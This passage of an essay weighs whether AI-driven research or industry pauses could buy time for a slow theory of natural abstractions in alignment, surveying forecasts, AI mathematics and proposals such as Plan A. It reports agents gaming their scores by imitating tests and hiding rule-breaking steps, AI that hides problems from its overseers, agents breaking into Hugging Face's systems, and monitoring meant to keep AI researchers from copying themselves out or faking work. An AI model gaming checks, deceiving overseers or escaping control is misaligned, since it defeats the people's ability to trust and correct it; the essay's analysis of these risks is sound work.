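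In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the shift is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He would be surprised to reach the end of 2028 with no slowdown and nothing close to such a researcher. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or has no fallback in case AI takes longer. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whom Wentworth once saw as working on roughly the same problem as himself, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

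The best case against these forecasts uses records of how AI performs in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters often track the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a human would take. At 80 per cent reliability, this length grew far more slowly on OpenAI's real research tasks between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam suggests that test tasks are misleadingly tidy because they have to be scored automatically. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so Naam and METR could each be right about the companies they examined.

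Larger groups of forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The forecasts were for a demanding kind of AGI, one that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance of such AGI arriving before 2100 at 80 per cent and, assuming it does, gave 2050 as the date. Together, these figures imply a 60 per cent chance that it does not arrive by 2050. The experts answered before METR made its estimate, and some would probably give earlier dates now.

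In late July 2026, the median forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The definition includes passing a long adversarial conversation test and being able to assemble a model car. The median for "weakly general AI", which has to pass easier tests, was August 2028.

The table shows how much probability each forecast assigns to later dates. It includes an August forecast by Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project for when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

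| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate | Probability left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Less than 50% after 2027 |
| | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% from 2028 onwards |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 20% after January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 | 50% after October 2032 |
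| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050 if before 2100 | About 60% after 2050 or not this century |

Only the Forecasting Research Institute's experts clearly put most of their probability on later decades. The milestones aren't directly comparable, since an Automated Coder might exist years before an AI that outperforms experts at everything. Halstead's 20 per cent for dates after January 2035 is probably out of date, because he and his colleagues now forecast much earlier dates.

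The forecasts may change again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the November update, has recorded his forecasts for years, though not always for the same milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. It was 2028 in early 2025, and by January 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at the end of 2030 again. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Work on a theory that needs a decade or more can't stop and restart each time forecasts like these change.

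Researchers who take the shortest forecasts seriously can still have a reason to work on slow theory if they also give some weight to AI taking decades. Suppose someone assigns a 70 per cent chance to a fast case, in which AI takes 3 years on average, and a 30 per cent chance to a slow case, in which it takes 25. The four-stage programme then has a 16 per cent chance of finishing before AI arrives, and nine tenths of that chance comes from the slow case. If the fast case is given 95 per cent and the slow case 5 per cent, the programme's chance falls to 4 per cent, but more than half of it still comes from the slow case.

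## Whether AI researchers or a slowdown could supply the missing time

A theory that needs decades at today's pace could still be ready in time if AI did much of the research, or if companies and governments delayed very capable AI. Wentworth expects that if timelines are short, alignment researchers will have to hand some of their work to AI. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he and Lorell intend to work on the foundations until very late, because people will need to understand the subject well enough to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

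### The client and the expert

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who hand alignment to an AI with a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

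An expert with a client like this might supply something that looks right and hide its faults. The two might also misunderstand each other without realising it, or a well-meaning expert might guess wrongly what the client wants. The client won't notice these failures, so trying again doesn't help. Clients who know nothing about a subject also can't tell good experts from confident bad ones. Developers face the same problem when they train an AI by rewarding good answers, because they have to recognise a good answer before they can reward it. Wentworth adds in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that this kind of training rewards an AI for hiding problems, which makes it harder to delegate to.

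In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. Colleagues inspect the network and find that it is only predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet. Their boss is relieved that it isn't lying and trusts the answer, although the answer has nothing to do with what would happen. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

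A better interface can prevent some errors. One aircraft had identical levers for the landing gear and the flaps, and pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident until somebody put a small rubber wheel on its lever. But the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, so Wentworth thinks the best remedy is for the client to learn the subject. Even partial knowledge helps. If he is right, an unfinished theory of abstraction could help a good deal, because the people who worked on it would be better at directing an AI to finish it.

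A reviewer of the post replied that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it, because otherwise someone who had solved alignment could never convince anybody else. The reviewer considered training an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but noted that nobody could test whether the training had worked for alignment research in particular. A reckless company might also follow reckless advice from its own AI. The reviewer still thought that cautious people could gain something from delegating to AI if they moved one step at a time.

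How much time AI researchers could supply depends on the kind of work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* expresses the most optimism about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and suggests using that research to help automate the more conceptual work.

### Proofs, definitions and judgement

Research on natural latents includes proving theorems, finding definitions, and judging whether a definition captures the idea behind it. Wentworth and Lorell had already stated their conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents precisely, so the remaining task was to prove or disprove it. Assessing Soares's complaint about the resampling theorem required judgement, because no proof could have settled whether a theorem about infinitely many variables explains the concept of a window.

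AI has recently become very good at proving mathematical results. In May 2026, OpenAI shared a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported progress on ten more long-standing problems. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

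On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model, covering 372 groups of results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro on average. OpenAI also says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

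OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. It revised 14 more. About 42 per cent of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thinks some may contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

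A system this capable could plausibly have saved Wentworth and Lorell months of work on their conjecture. Writing their first proof in Lean would also have exposed the false lemma in it.

But a proof that passes in Lean can differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof, so the Lean check did not test the original argument.

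They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

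This matters because researchers want to learn from a proof why a theorem about abstraction holds and when it might fail, so they need an accurate explanation as well as a proof that Lean accepts. If they needed only to know that the theorem was true, the problem would be minor, because the definition of a natural latent takes a few lines and a person can check that the Lean version matches it.

Automating proofs also has a limited effect on the programme's speed. If proving takes up 40 per cent of the work, even instant proofs would make the programme only 1.7 times as fast. To get the threefold gain that Wentworth and Lorell wanted in 2024, proving would have to be at least two thirds of the work. But they spend most of their time working out what to prove. For example, they ask how the mathematics should treat a solid object that can be simulated either as connected particles or as a grid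 of cells that light up wherever part of the object is. Wentworth thinks that inexperienced theorists go wrong mainly by adopting makeshift definitions, and a proof system will readily derive theorems from a bad definition.

However, fast proofs could also speed up the search for good definitions. If a theorist could learn by evening what follows from a definition proposed that morning, they could discard many bad ones in a month. If Wentworth and Lorell had been able to settle their conjecture quickly, they would have known much sooner how much they lost by adopting the stricter definition of redundancy. I think testing definitions this way is the most promising use of current AI for the theory, and it fits Wentworth's view of delegation because the theorist knows exactly what to ask.

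### Alignment research with a score

AI can also do experimental research when there is a good way to score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a way to train a small language model, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and read the score.

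The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance a method closed on several tests. Chen and colleagues combined the test results using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to methods that do badly on any one test. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third scores 40 per cent, compared with 57 per cent under an ordinary average. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

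Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

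Parts of Wentworth's programme could use the same approach. The mediation and redundancy errors give any proposed latent a score, so agents could test thousands of candidates in a trained network. Agents could also compete to build the fluid simulator that Wentworth and Lorell attempted, since its accuracy is easy to measure. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, so even two people with modest funding could afford many attempts.

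Agents might find ways to score well without making progress. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of them. Examples included building training data to imitate a test and hiding a step that broke the rules. An agent looking for natural latents could cheat easily if it were allowed to choose the observations. It could pick two patches of an image that have nothing in common, for which a constant is a perfect natural latent. Someone would have to rule this out in advance, along with less obvious tricks. A fluid simulator would be harder to fake, but the fastest one might not use natural latents.

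Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public tests, and contrast these with harder tasks such as finding hidden knowledge in a model. Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they fit Wentworth's argument, because the people who caught the failures had already worked on the questions.

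### Whether people could keep up

Even correct results can arrive faster than people can understand them. If a specialist needed a week to read each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 14 years. At a meeting in London in October, mathematicians complained of papers that were almost impossible to follow. OpenAI has also said that its model proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another famous question, but a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

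A theory of abstraction would have far fewer qualified readers, since so few people work on it. If an AI produced a long theorem about how networks store concepts, these readers would need to decide whether its definition of a concept covered the ones that matter for safety, which is harder than checking a proof. A mistake could leave them confident about an AI whose idea of a person was slightly wrong.

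AI labour also has to speed up the theory more than it speeds up AI development. If it makes both twice as fast, the theorists' chance of finishing first doesn't change. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes it as somewhat reassuring that results are hard to evaluate in AI development too, since this could slow the development of more capable AI, and companies have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. But mistakes in other fields may matter less, and AI that is good at science in general may not arrive until more capable systems are already close, which would be too late. Mathematics could be an exception, because a computer can check a proof immediately, while a company may need weeks to find out whether a new training method works.

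### Delays of weeks, years and decades

The other way to get more time is to slow AI down. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's computer systems, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses gave engineers time to improve security, but a few weeks is too short to help develop a theory that may need decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which might gain a year or two.

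The AI Futures Project's Plan A is more ambitious. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the plan's writers, describes a deal in which the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Companies would keep building better AI under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, then pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. These systems would then spend about ten years on alignment and other problems, although the scenario itself has them fully aligned by around 2040.

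The table shows how much different delays would help if very capable AI would otherwise arrive in exactly five years. It uses the earlier example of four research stages that average five years each at today's speed. The last column assumes that AI labour makes the research three times as fast during the extra years.

| Extra time | Possible source | Chance of finishing at today's speed | Chance at triple speed during the delay |
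|---|---|---|---|
| None | No slowdown | 2% | 2% |
| 6 weeks | Pauses like those of 2026 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 years | Coordination between companies | 5% | 18% |
| 10 years | A pause like Plan A's | 35% | 92% |
| 20 years | A long international halt | 73% | More than 99% |

The stage lengths in the table are still invented, but they show how AI labour and a slowdown could achieve much more together than either could alone. While a limit on capabilities is in force, AI can speed up the theory without bringing more dangerous AI closer. The theorists would also have years to learn enough to judge the AI's work, as Wentworth recommends.

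Plan A hopes for tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work. Research on natural abstractions has probably had no more than 50 since 2021. But if each insight depends on the one before, most of that work couldn't be done in parallel, so the gain may be closer to threefold than to what those totals suggest. Threefold could also be too low, because AI researchers can work day and night and copy what they learn to one another.

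The best outcome that *Introducing Plan A* describes for this research is close to what Wentworth wants. A more mathematical kind of AI would replace today's systems, and people could prove things about it, ideally including that it is aligned. The plan doesn't assume that the AI researchers are trustworthy at the start. They would work in guarded data centres with connections too slow for them to copy themselves out, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitored them. Early research would focus on getting them to do good alignment work instead of faking it. These precautions could stop an AI from escaping, but wouldn't by themselves reveal a subtle flaw in a definition, so Wentworth's objection would still apply.

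The plan's scenario also assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests. The inspection technology would take another year or two to develop. If negotiations failed or took until the 2030s, very capable AI might arrive before the pause could begin.

### Why not wait longer

MIRI hopes for a much longer halt, and the table suggests why a theorist might agree. The essay on Plan A, however, gives several reasons to end a halt within a decade or two. Treaties break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 after a few decades of such agreements. Each side might also hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks would be enough to build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Chips and training methods keep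 improving, so eventually a university's computers might do what now takes a giant data centre. During the halt, the world would also have to face war, engineered pandemics and other threats without help from more advanced AI.

These objections are strongest if the halt comes early and stops all progress. A halt that also restricted chip production and research on training methods would be harder to evade, but it would need much more intrusive enforcement. Someone who thinks AI built without a finished theory will probably kill everyone could accept those drawbacks, and would prefer a halt that might fail after 15 years to no halt.

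Plan A allows a longer wait later. Once people are certain that the expert-level systems are aligned, those systems would take control of things like nuclear weapons, and could then spend until 2100 making sure that a superintelligence would be safe. A slow theory would have time to mature, but it would come too late to help people decide whether to trust the expert-level systems with that much power, unless a simpler version was enough for AI at that level.

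Enhancing human intelligence, which Benson-Tilsen favours, would supply better theorists and better judges of AI's work. The main difficulty is that it also takes time. An unusually gifted child born next year would probably not be doing original research until around 2050, well after Plan A's pause would end. Methods that worked on adults would be much faster, but they haven't been invented yet. Enhancing children therefore can't replace a long halt for anyone who expects very capable AI within ten years, though it does give them a reason to want one. Enhanced researchers might also choose to make AI more capable instead of making it safe.
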